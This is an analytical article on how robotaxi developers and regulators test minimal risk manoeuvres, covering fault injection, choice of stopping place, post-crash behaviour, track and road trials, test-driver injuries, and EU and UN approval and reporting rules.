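Tian and colleagues looked for such cases by combining faults that have the same cause. Camera and lidar usually compensated for each other when each lost different information. The exception was strong light, which overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time. Neither could then compensate for the other, and safety violations became much more frequent. The two sensors work in different ways, but both depend on light. Radar uses radio waves, so it should be less vulnerable to strong light, but it has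 other weaknesses, such as ghost objects.

The researchers did not combine unrelated sensor faults because these rarely occur at the same moment. That is a sensible way to limit the number of tests, except when a fault can stay hidden for weeks, because a second, unrelated fault could occur in that time. Combinations can be harmful even when the system tolerates each fault alone, so a developer should test hidden faults together with later ones. The EU requirement to check a fault in any individual unit would not by itself uncover these cases. Engineers have to trace which units share a power supply, mounting, network connection or piece of software, and then make them fail together.

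### Brakes, steering and the remote link

The recent experiments concentrate on cameras, lidar and computing. Brake and steering faults need at least as much attention because they limit how the taxi can respond. At 50 km/h, a taxi braking at 4 m/s², the target limit for an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) under EU rules, needs 24 metres to stop. If a leak reduces its braking to 2 m/s², it needs 48 metres. The rules require the MRM to take the remaining braking or steering performance into account.

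An ADS that detects weak brakes can leave a larger gap and choose a stopping place farther ahead. If it doesn't detect the fault, it may choose a place that is too close. Testers can check for this on a rig with real brake components by reducing the brake pressure before braking, during braking and just before the taxi stops. They should test the steering separately, since a taxi that can brake but not steer may have to stop in its lane.

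A lost remote connection is less urgent when the ADS can drive without help. It becomes dangerous if the taxi is waiting for an operator's answer, such as when it is halfway around a blocked lane. To test this, engineers can cut the link, slow it down or deliver messages out of order. Slow or outdated messages are a particular concern because an operator may approve a manoeuvre that was safe several seconds ago but is now unsafe.

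Stopping whenever the teleoperation link fails is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should not be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings. A fault-injection test should therefore place traffic behind the taxi and people near its path, and continue after the ADS commands a stop.

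### What developers have published

Much of the detailed public evidence concerns Apollo, because outsiders can obtain its software. Tian and colleagues count Apollo among the four leading industrial driving systems and note that the other three are not publicly available. NVIDIA researchers contributed to the DriveFI study, which included the company's own system, but it dates from 2019 and covers only selected computing faults. Waymo's detailed account of its collision avoidance tests excludes component failures.

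In the EU, the approval authority can see considerably more, because the developer must let it inspect the hazard analysis, the test plans and the results, including those from tests on rigs. The developer must preserve this material for ten years after production of the vehicle ends. It keeps the material confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare how quickly different robotaxis detect the same fault or how often they respond to it with a safe stop.

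## Track tests and supervised road trials of emergency stops

Engineers can confirm on a test rig that the ADS commands a stop after a fault. They need a real car, first on a closed track and then in traffic, to see whether the tyres grip, whether the taxi ends up at the kerb or half across a cycle lane, and whether the driver behind reacts in time.

### What makes a good stop

Under the European Commission's rules, a robotaxi performing a minimal risk manoeuvre must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It must also stop in the safest possible place, warn other road users, and pass checks before it leaves the resulting stopped state, called the minimal risk condition.

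Braking at a constant rate from 50 km/h gives these results:

| Braking | Distance | Time | Role in the EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s² | 40 m | 5.8 s | General limit in ordinary driving with standing or unbelted passengers |
| 4 m/s² | 24 m | 3.5 s | Target limit for an MRM |
| 6 m/s² | 16 m | 2.3 s | Emergency braking with belted passengers |

The 4 m/s² limit protects the people behind the taxi as well as those inside. Suppose a car is following 15 metres behind at the same 50 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car stops with about 2 metres to spare if the taxi brakes at 4 m/s², but hits the taxi at about 30 km/h if the taxi brakes at 6 m/s².

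Even 4 m/s² is a hard stop by everyday standards. *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2020) cites data on 107 drivers who covered 110,000 miles. In 99.9 per cent of the cases where they slowed down, they braked at less than 0.41 g (about 4 m/s²). Drivers rarely see the car ahead stop that hard, so a developer should treat 4 m/s² as a maximum and use gentler braking when the fault allows it. A taxi that has lost its link to remote assistance usually has time for a gentle stop. After a severe failure, the EU rules allow a taxi to brake harder than 4 m/s².

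Testers need their own instruments to check all this. The EU rules require the ADS to log when an MRM begins and when the taxi reaches the MRC, but the timestamps only have to be accurate to within a second, and at 50 km/h the taxi covers 14 metres in that time. A test report should also give the peak braking as well as the average, because a stop that averages 4 m/s² can briefly reach 8 m/s².

### In the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space

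The EU rules don't rank stopping places. A proposal for the guidance that accompanies the new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives four examples of them, also unranked. In each, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The proposal doesn't specify how the car should get there, because that depends on the situation and on what the car can still do.

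| Stopping place | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane | The taxi stops soonest and doesn't have to change lanes. | Another vehicle may run into it, or it may block an ambulance. |
| On the shoulder | Most traffic can get past. | The taxi has to steer there with a fault, and a cyclist or a parked van may be in the way. |
| Beyond the next highway exit | The taxi is clear of fast traffic. | It may have to drive for minutes with a fault. |
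| In the nearest parking space | Passengers can get out away from moving traffic. | The space may be several streets away, past many pedestrians. |

Stopping in the lane ends the danger from the taxi's movement, but other drivers then have to avoid it. In a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, a taxi that stands for 20 minutes forces about 200 drivers to stop or go around it. On a motorway, the first few may be unable to do either. If a lorry changes lanes and reveals the taxi 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² will still hit it at about 64 km/h.

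On a narrow street, the main problem may be that an ambulance can't get past the stopped vehicle. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, lists disruption to emergency services in San Francisco and Dallas. The EU's general provisions require tests to confirm that the automated driving system doesn't obstruct traffic by performing too many minimal risk manoeuvres.

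Testers therefore need to set a pass mark for the stopping place before a track test, and the Stanford essay's "expected" condition is a good basis for it. If a taxi has lost its lidar but can still steer and brake, and there is an empty shoulder 60 metres ahead, it is expected to stop on the shoulder. If the steering has failed, it is expected to stop in its lane. Testers can then repeat the test with a dummy cyclist on the shoulder, or move the cyclist there after the taxi has begun to pull over. A taxi that keeps to its original plan would pass when the shoulder is empty but fail when the cyclist moves there partway through.

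### Must a developer report a stop in a bad place?

The new UN rules require the manufacturer to report when an automated driving system (ADS) fails to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) when necessary. They are less clear about a taxi that reaches the MRC but stops just past a blind bend. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International argued in April 2026 that the regulation does not require a report in that case, or for conflicts that occur while the car is coming to a stop. SAE also noted that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place.

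The guidance can't close this gap because it explains the rules GlobalAutoRegs describes without adding obligations. A version dated 13 November went to the UN vehicle forum's November session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

SAE's position is reasonable, because companies would report very different things if each had to guess what "unsafe" means. But it also means that a taxi could stop across the exit of a fire station every week without the developer having to report any failure to reach the MRC. The developer can address this before launch by writing its own definition of an unsafe stop. It might count as unsafe any stop on a level crossing, inside a junction, in front of an emergency exit, or where drivers behind have less than 100 metres of clear view. Test staff can apply the definition to every stop on the track and on the road, and the authority can ask for the totals.

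### After a collision

EU rules require a robotaxi to stop after an accident and wait for checks, but the minimum set of physical tests does not include a collision. In the United States, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 A Vision for Safety* lists post-crash behaviour among its 12 safety elements, but the guidance is voluntary. Developers therefore have to design most tests of post-crash behaviour themselves.

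The taxi first has to detect the contact. If a 1,500-kilogram car runs into a stationary 2,200-kilogram taxi at 30 km/h and the two move on together, the taxi's speed changes by about 12 km/h. An 80-kilogram person running into it at 18 km/h changes its speed by only about 0.6 km/h. A motion sensor that reliably detects the car may miss the person, so the ADS also needs other evidence, such as camera images of someone falling or readings from pressure sensors in the bodywork.

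An accident in Miami Beach in July 2026 would make a good model for a test. According to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, another car hit a cyclist during a U-turn, and the bicycle struck the front of a stationary Waymo robotaxi. Nobody reported damage, but the cyclist was seriously injured. On a track, testers could slide a bicycle into the taxi's bumper, lay a dummy on the road ahead, and see whether the automated driving system (ADS) treats the event as a collision.

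A robotaxi should stay still by default after contact, because the Cruise robotaxi dragged its victim while pulling over. Exceptions include a fire nearby or a stop on a level crossing. Before the test, the developer has to define these exceptions and what the ADS must check about the space around the car before it moves.

The European Commission's March 2026 amendment contains a useful model for testing how vehicles locate people, although it applies to self-parking cars, not taxis. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" around a stationary car, which must not set off, and then remove the object. The amendment also requires the car to go directly to the minimal risk condition (MRC) when it detects that it has been damaged.

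A taxi developer could repeat the placement test after a staged impact. Eight positions around the car with three postures in each, plus two positions underneath for a dummy lying flat, would make 26 cases, or 52 if each were run by day and by night. The parking rule has a weakness that the developer should not copy. It lets the manufacturer specify the smallest relevant object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If a manufacturer chose a standing child, the test might never include an adult lying flat against a wheel.

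In an emergency, passengers must also be able to leave a stationary vehicle, and automatic doors must unlock by themselves once it is safe. If the design relies on remote operators, they must be able to open a powered door. These requirements can conflict. If there is smoke in the cabin and lorries are passing on the left, unlocking every door and keeping them all locked are both dangerous. Engineers can test this with volunteers in a parked taxi, cutting the main power or blocking one door to see whether people still find the safe exit.

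An operator may have to give permission before the taxi drives on, so the trials should test the operator's judgement too. In one version of the test, the dummy lies out of the cameras' view. The operator should then refuse permission until someone at the scene has looked, even if every image shows an empty road.

### Staging an impact without wrecking the car

The EU rules forbid tests that would endanger staff and allow significant damage to the car only if no other method is available. Testers may use soft targets and moving platforms instead of people and vehicles, as long as these have the properties relevant to the sensors. A foam pedestrian that looks realistic to a camera but reflects radar waves poorly would make the test misleading.

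Developers can split a crash test into parts that do little damage. In one run, a soft target hits the taxi at low speed to test whether the ADS detects contact. In another, engineers send the ADS the signals of a severe impact and disconnect the sensors that the impact would have destroyed. Both runs should continue for several minutes after the taxi stops. Many track tests end when the vehicle stops, but the Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco made its mistake after stopping.

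The robotic platforms that usually carry test dummies are low enough for a car to drive over without damage, so they are safe for testing collisions. But a flat platform is unlikely to lift the car's body or make a wheel slip, as a person under the car might. To test whether the ADS notices the resistance, engineers would need a heavier dummy lying directly on the ground and a taxi moving no faster than walking pace.

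### Track procedures since 2018

Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) made an early American attempt at a standard procedure in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, written for NHTSA. Their sample tests combine four elements: a manoeuvre, the conditions of the ODD, the objects and events the car must respond to, and its behaviour when something fails. For example, a tester could combine a merge at 15 mph (24 km/h) with a lost sensor. Each sample procedure also sets out the staff, track, measurements and success criteria.

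Thorn and his co-authors also listed three ways to respond when the ADS can't continue: hand over to a human, stop in the lane, or leave the lane and park. They suggested a hierarchy of responses because the best one depends on the failure and the conditions at the time. A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so the choice between stopping in the lane and parking at the kerb matters more.

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, concentrated on traffic instead. In *Mcity ABC Test*, Peng (2019) proposed combining accelerated evaluation of the most common risky situations, tests of behaviour competence in many ordinary ones, and corner cases at the limits of the ODD. Mcity compiled 50 competence scenarios and found that its track could accommodate 35 of those relevant to major crashes. No test facility could produce controlled rain or snow for a large number of scenarios, so Peng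 suggested testing the sensors separately in bad weather.

Peng's main objection to older track tests was that developers knew the exact speeds and distances in advance and could tune their cars to them. In the Mcity test, staff draw the values at random but give every car the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases. They set the boundaries by how quickly and how hard the car must brake:

- Between easy and moderate, the car has 0.6 seconds to react and brakes at 0.23 g.
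- Between moderate and hard, it has 0.4 seconds and brakes at 0.41 g.
- Between hard and impossible, it has 0.2 seconds and brakes at 0.65 g.

For a car that cuts in at a closing speed of 20 km/h, these boundaries correspond to gaps of about 10, 6 and 3.5 metres. The earlier example with a 6-metre gap therefore only just counts as hard, and the one with a 3-metre gap counts as impossible. To produce such small differences reliably, Mcity equips both vehicles with precise satellite positioning and controls the other vehicle so that it arrives at the right moment.

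Newer results from the same university cast doubt on the method's assumption that cases that require harder braking are also harder for the ADS. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the open-source system Autoware.Universe through 14 scenarios in a simulated Mcity, and it passed 6. In one case, which the researchers considered low risk, a pedestrian stepped into the road almost 15 metres ahead. The car braked only when it was very close, at no more than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian. In another failure, it reacted within a second but braked at only 3 m/s², when avoiding the crash required more than 4.3.

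Continuous simulated traffic also revealed unnecessary stops. At a small roundabout, the software recalculated its path around a car that had edged in, and then got stuck. At a green light, it stopped for a car on the cross street because it did not account for that car's red light. The roundabout problem occurred only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other. A fixed track scenario would probably have missed it, but once engineers know the positions, they can reproduce them with a platform.

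The team then tested a Tesla Model 3 on the real track, using Full Self-Driving, which requires human supervision. Platforms carried a dummy vehicle and a dummy child. The car received no data from the test equipment, so it had to rely on its own sensors. It passed all ten cases, five with a vehicle turning across its path and five with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues rightly present this as a demonstration of the method, because a car that fails a quarter of all such cases would still pass ten random ones about once in every 18 attempts.

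None of the 14 scenarios begins with a broken part or a crash. In the EU's physical tests, testers may deliberately cause faults to trigger an emergency stop, and may take the car to the limits of its ODD. The authority must also conduct or witness a lane change during an MRM, if the car is capable of one. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a developer to tune the car to known values. It could use the same freedom to combine a Mcity-style cut-in with a lidar failure, so that the taxi has to avoid another car while pulling over.

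### From the track to public roads

Once the taxi stops reliably on the track, developers send it into traffic with a test driver at the wheel. The EU rules assign some tests to public roads from the start, including junctions, roundabouts, roadworks, instructions from an enforcement officer, and parking. Road trials also produce unplanned events, such as a delivery van blocking the only place to stop.

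The test driver makes the trial safer but often interrupts the behaviour the developer wants to observe. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 May 2024, a car travelling at about 86 mph (138 km/h), according to Waymo, hit the rear corner of one of the company's test vehicles, which was in autonomous mode on a Los Angeles freeway. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* reports that the test driver then took manual control and stopped on the right-hand shoulder. That was sensible, but it means the crash provides little evidence of where the ADS would have stopped.

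Developers can get some of this evidence more safely by injecting a fault on a quiet street and telling the safety driver to intervene only if someone is in danger. The ADS then completes the stop, and staff can record where the taxi stops, how long it stays there and what other drivers do. Most drivers will pass a stationary car without trouble, but a few will cross into oncoming traffic, and staff can't measure how many on a closed track.

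After that, companies often remove the test driver and let employees ride as passengers, which requires a separate permit in California. These rides test whether remote staff answer a call from the cabin and whether the taxi stops sensibly when a passenger asks it to. EU law requires the taxi to let passengers request an MRM, so employees should try requesting one on a bridge, in a tunnel and just before a junction.

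Employees are easier passengers than most people because they know how the car works, wear their seat belts and are unlikely to panic or fall asleep. Some should therefore play more difficult roles, such as a passenger who doesn't speak the language of the announcements or one who opens the door as soon as the car slows down.

### Exercises with fire crews, police and remote operators

The EU rules require the automated driving system (ADS) to interact safely with police, road workers and emergency crews. The operating manual must contain instructions for public authorities in case of failures. An exercise can test whether those instructions work for someone reading them for the first time. For example, the taxi stands in its lane on a narrow street with a simulated fault while a fire engine approaches from behind. Testers time how long the crew waits until the taxi is out of the way.

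Where a taxi is designed to be driven manually out of the way after an MRM, EU rules limit this driving to 6 km/h unless the car has a full manual mode. The person in control may stand outside with a remote control, no more than 10 metres away. At 6 km/h, moving the taxi 20 metres takes 12 seconds, so most of the delay is likely to come from finding someone who has the remote control and is allowed to use it. An exercise at night, with a crew in gloves and breathing masks, will reveal this delay far better than a demonstration in a car park.

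Trials also need to cover passengers who don't respond. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* says that companies don't publish figures on sleeping customers or emergencies during a ride. Officials in Austin said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. In a drill, an actor ignores every announcement, and an operator has to decide whether the person is asleep or ill. The testers note how long this takes, where the taxi waits, and whether the ambulance crew can find the car and open its doors. Calling an ambulance every time would be safe for the passenger but would keep crews from other people who need them.

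Remote assistance can perform well in all these exercises and still fail when many taxis need help at once. Suppose five operators look after 300 taxis, and each request takes two minutes. If each taxi asks for help once every five hours, the operators are busy 40 per cent of the time. If a power cut makes all 300 taxis ask at once, the last one waits about two hours, or about one hour with twice as many operators.

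A developer can rehearse many taxis stopping at once without blocking a city. Remote operators work at their normal desks while a computer sends them requests from simulated taxis. Once a long queue has built up, the drill should simulate the loss of part of the mobile network. It should also include some requests that the operators ought to refuse, since people under pressure may start to approve everything. The EU authority has to check scenarios involving connection problems and the absence of a remote operator, and the drill would provide useful evidence for both.

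### What interventions can and can't show

Testers call it a disengagement when a test driver takes over or the ADS switches itself off. Each disengagement can become a new test scenario. Engineers simulate what would have happened without the takeover, as Waymo did, and identify what went wrong. They then replace the event's speeds and distances with ranges and test similar cases. After the Los Angeles crash, for example, they could vary the point of impact, the sensors that break, and the number of lanes between the car and the shoulder. They can then run the most important cases on the track.

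The number of disengagements is much less useful. Peng accepts it as one measure but warns that companies can easily manipulate both it and the number of miles driven. He cites a 2018 General Motors report, which found that situations such as left turns and lanes blocked by construction could be up to 40 times as frequent per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

Disengagement rates depend on where the cars drive. Suppose one company has a disengagement every 10,000 miles on quiet roads, and another has one every 2,000 miles in a dense city with 40 times as many difficult situations per mile. The second company's cars disengage five times as often per mile, but they handle eight times as many difficult situations between disengagements. The rates also depend on the test drivers. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, while a driver who trusts the car too much may let a dangerous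 situation develop. If managers reward low numbers, drivers have a reason to wait longer before taking over.

For each takeover, a more useful record would give the reason, the simulated outcome and the resulting test. An authority could then ask whether the problem had come back after the software changed.

### Injured test drivers

Workplace injury records provide some of the clearest evidence about hard stops in road trials. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, based on US safety agency data that TechCrunch obtained. The injuries included whiplash and sprains from sudden braking and swerving. 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026) attributes 16 of them to Waymo's driving contractor and up to 8 to Zoox, and says collisions did not cause the injuries.

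The stops had different causes. One Waymo vehicle braked hard for children in its path, and the test driver needed 175 days off work. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reports that a driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking. Zoox drivers described stops for debris that didn't exist. They also described "nogo" events, in which an internal problem shuts down the whole automated system and the car stops abruptly.

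Each cause calls for a different test. If there really were children in the road, braking hard may have been right, and engineers should check whether the taxi could have slowed down earlier. Detecting debris that doesn't exist is a perception error, which engineers can study by replaying the sensor data to new software. They should test a shutdown on the fault-injection rig to find out whether a backup computer could have stopped the car more gently. A total shutdown at high speed may be severe enough for the EU rules to permit braking harder than 4 m/s², but such a stop could still endanger people inside the taxi or behind it.

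The EU tests for false alarms on a track by having the taxi drive towards something it can safely roll over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The taxi fails if it begins emergency braking harder than 5 m/s². This limit is generous, because a taxi that braked to a standstill at 4.9 m/s² would pass, even though the driver 15 metres behind in the earlier example would run into it at about 19 km/h. Motorcyclists are especially vulnerable to such stops. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation after two motorcycles ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly.

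Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and NHTSA closed its investigation after the software update. Yet Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. The test cars may have been running newer, less mature software, so these reports don't prove that the recall failed. But they suggest that developers should repeat the braking tests with every major software version, even after a regulator has accepted a fix.

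Waymo put the injuries in the context of tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Zoox said the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven, and that hard braking is sometimes necessary. Injuries per mile is a reasonable measure of the risk to employees, but a poor measure of how often the cars brake without good reason, because most hard stops probably injure nobody. A developer could instead report every stop with a deceleration above 4 m/s², along with its cause and the distance to the vehicle behind.

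Test drivers also face different risks from passengers. They sit close to the steering wheel, and one hurt a hand when the wheel turned suddenly. But they face forwards, watch the road and have some chance to brace themselves. A passenger may be asleep across the back seat with the belt undone. A developer can measure what a hard stop does to that passenger by running one on the track with an instrumented dummy in the same position.

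## How regulators judge the evidence before launch

An approval authority gets most of what it knows about a robotaxi from documents that the developer wrote. Its staff might spend two weeks with the taxi on a track and in traffic. By then the developer may have simulated thousands of near collisions, injected faults on a test rig and driven for years with test drivers. The authority can also audit the developer and repeat a small number of the tests.

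| Evidence | Who produces it | What the authority can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and list of scenarios | Developer | Read it and ask about missing cases |
| Simulation results | Developer | Check how the developer validated the simulator, and ask for reruns |
| Fault-injection results | Developer | Read the reports and repeat some faults on a complete car |
| Safety management records | Developer | Audit them and question staff |
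| Official tests | Authority, or a testing organisation acting for it | Choose the cases and watch the taxi respond |
| Incident reports after launch | Developer | Compare them with what the developer predicted |

An audit can find problems that no test drive would reveal. For example, if the hazard is a person lying beside a stationary taxi, an auditor can ask who first recorded it, which scenarios the engineers wrote for it, what failed, who approved the fix, and whether anyone repeated the test after the next software update. If the company's records cover only the first two questions, it probably handles other hazards the same way. Complete records are less conclusive, because a company can fully document a bad test, and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the cameras would detect the person.

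### How the EU approves a driverless taxi

In the EU, a developer applies for type approval, official confirmation that a vehicle design meets the rules. Regulation 2022/1426, which the Commission last amended in March 2026, originally covered three uses: driverless vehicles in a predefined area, driverless vehicles on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Robotaxis normally belong to the first group.

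The European Commission explains in the preamble that automated driving systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone, so the developer must also supply documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. In the application form, the developer describes the limits of the ODD, the sensors and computers, the strategy for safe stops, and the conditions in which the taxi calls an operator. The developer also provides acceptance criteria and the selection of nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and so helps decide how its own system is judged. The form also includes a statement from the manufacturer that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks.

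The minimum set of scenarios and fixed pass marks, such as the formula for cut-ins, limit this freedom. For scenarios the developer adds, the authority judges whether the safety concept deals with the relevant hazards and whether the simulation results are credible. Finally, the authority or a testing organisation it appoints, called a technical service, tests the car itself, including its response to faults.

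These tests are most useful as spot checks on the developer's much larger set of evidence. Suppose a developer reports 2,000 simulated cut-ins. The authority could pick ten cases close to the legal threshold, watch the developer rerun them, and stage two of them on a track. If the real taxi starts to brake 0.4 seconds later than the simulated one, the other 1,998 results are in doubt too. A close match in both track tests would be less informative, especially if the developer knew which cases to expect.

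Authorities in different countries could still interpret the same duty differently, so an expert sub-group of the European Commission (2025) has written guidance on the regulation. An EU approval covers only the vehicle, however. Member states keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles are used in traffic and how safely local transport services operate, so a developer with an EU approval may still need national or local permission to carry passengers.

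### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same requirements as both UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. According to CTV News, a vehicle approved under the 1958 agreement can be sold in the other participating countries without further checks, but the 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition.

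The United Nations will consider Regulation 185 adopted when the objection period ends in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. A country can also object only for itself, or give notice that it will not apply the regulation when it takes effect. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the official notice for Regulation 185.

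GTR 26 does not directly bind developers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that after the vote, each country is expected to start the process of writing all or part of the GTR into its own rules. A country that decides it can't do so must notify the forum in writing and give its reason. A US robotaxi company therefore has to follow GTR 26 only if the United States turns it into domestic law.

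Mutual recognition makes the first authority's judgement especially important. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that in January Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that merely receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. If that authority misses a weakness in the safety case, dozens of countries may accept the same taxi without examining the evidence again.

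### What the developer has to prove under the UN rules

The rules require companies to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, controlling changes and learning from incidents. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, these procedures must cover the automated driving system's whole life, from development to monitoring on the road, and are subject to audit.

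The guidance that accompanies the rules will partly determine how thorough that audit is. Two proposals from July 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would weaken that guidance. One replaces the expectation that companies actively develop their staff's competence through structured training with a check that training plans exist and are kept up to date. The other replaces a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of such channels. An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that a plan exists, but it is more useful to find out whether a night-shift operator knows what to do when a taxi reports an impact, which takes much longer.

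Developers must also show that their test environments are credible, which for simulation includes documenting the limits of the tools. In January's draft, some of these requirements also covered the qualifications of the people who work with the simulator. Under a European Commission proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, test participants should reflect the range of skills and behaviour expected of real users, and should not all be engineers.

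In the same proposals, the Commission encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number of tests, but the revised text drops references to statistical methods for judging the sample size. One developer could therefore submit 40 tests of safe stops and another 4,000, each with a plausible explanation. Forty well-chosen faults may reveal more than 4,000 variations of a loose connector, but the assessor has to know enough to tell well-chosen tests from repetitive ones.

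The safety case brings this evidence together. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account, contrasts this approach with a single pass-or-fail performance metric. For a claim such as "the taxi stays still after hitting someone", the developer would have to explain how the taxi detects contact, show test results for different positions of the body, and address cases where detection fails. An assessor can challenge any of these steps. The Commission's proposed guidance also lists four criteria for judging whether the tests cover enough: the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. It acknowledges that none of these is sufficient alone.

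### Confirmatory tests

Under the UN rules, an assessor can check the developer's claims with confirmatory tests. The Commission's proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets the assessor choose scenarios using the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be virtual if the simulator is suited to them, and may cover conditions inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Tests outside the ODD are particularly relevant to emergency stops, because a taxi that drives into unexpected fog must detect that it has left its permitted conditions and respond safely.

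SAE International proposed narrowing the stated purpose of confirmatory testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the purpose would change from verifying that the manufacturer's own testing is "trustworthy" to verifying that it is "accurate". The proposal would exempt road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. An assessor who thinks scenarios are missing could ask the manufacturer for more evidence, under protocols that both sides agree on.

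A simple calculation supports SAE's view of what the tests can do. If an assessor repeats 30 of the developer's tests, chosen at random, and one in ten of the reported results is wrong, the assessor has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error. But if the results are honest and the taxi fails in one out of every 100 relevant situations, 30 random tests will turn up no failure about 74 per cent of the time. Confirmatory tests can therefore expose an unreliable developer but will often miss a rare weakness. An assessor is more likely to find one by testing situations where the safety case looks thin, such as a fault during a safe stop, than by choosing tests at random.

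"Accurate" is still a little too narrow, because a developer can report accurately on tests that were too easy, and the assessor needs to be able to say so. The requirement to agree on protocols could also weaken the tests if it lets the developer learn the speeds and distances in advance.

A collision during these tests, or during the manufacturer's own road tests, doesn't automatically end the application. SAE has proposed that the manufacturer should analyse the root cause of every such collision. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how the final version deals with the cause. This is sensible because a fixed limit on collisions would encourage manufacturers to avoid difficult tests. But the manufacturer would be explaining its own crash, so the assessor should also have the raw sensor data.

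The laboratories that carry out the tests do not need accreditation either. The Commission's proposed guidance mentions ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for competent and impartial laboratories, as a useful reference but does not require it.

### Reporting after the launch

When the authority approves a robotaxi, it is partly predicting how the vehicle will perform, and the UN rules require the developer to report how it actually performs. According to Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, the draft rules call for prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

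The thresholds for reporting are disputed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated cars in the United States, objects to a threshold based on "medical attention" because it could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. It also doubts that towing is a good sign of a serious crash, because minor damage to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive. These are fair points about severity, but cases of towing after minor damage are very useful for finding weak points. When a light knock to one sensor leaves a taxi stranded in traffic, regulators can learn something about its backup systems, even if nobody was hurt.

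A failed safe stop is also reportable, but under the July proposals for the guidance, what counts as a failure depends heavily on the developer's safety case. The proposals add the example of an ADS that doesn't reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes, and they remove the text about where the car stops. A taxi that exactly follows a poor stopping plan would not match that example. The working group postponed the question of how to treat a stopping place that contributes to a later collision.

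Crash reports arrive after the harm is done, so the Commission is also studying indicators that might give earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test on US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead picked out the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883), and time to collision did so about 83 per cent of the time (0.832). These results are promising for rear-end conflicts, but neither measure would reveal that a stationary taxi can't detect a person beside its wheel.

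Consumer Reports wants each report to state whether the taxi had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant part had failed, whether the taxi had begun a safe stop and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants the number of miles driven with the automated driving system active, because without it an authority can't tell whether ten failed stops in a month mean that the fleet is dangerous or just very large.

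### Permits in California, Texas, Britain, Japan and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and there is no federal type approval. NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls. In July 2026 the agency opened a year-long comment period for new voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, driverless deployment and behaviour after a crash. For now, the states largely decide whether a robotaxi service can open.

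| Place | Permission | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Separate permits from the motor vehicle department for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use; further permits from the utilities commission to carry passengers | The company's own tests and certifications, and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
| Texas | State authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, under a law passed in 2025 | The company's certifications, including that the car can reach a minimal risk condition, and a plan for emergency crews |
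| United Kingdom | Authorisation of the vehicle and permits for passenger services, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An assessment against careful and competent human drivers; permits also involve consulting the emergency services |
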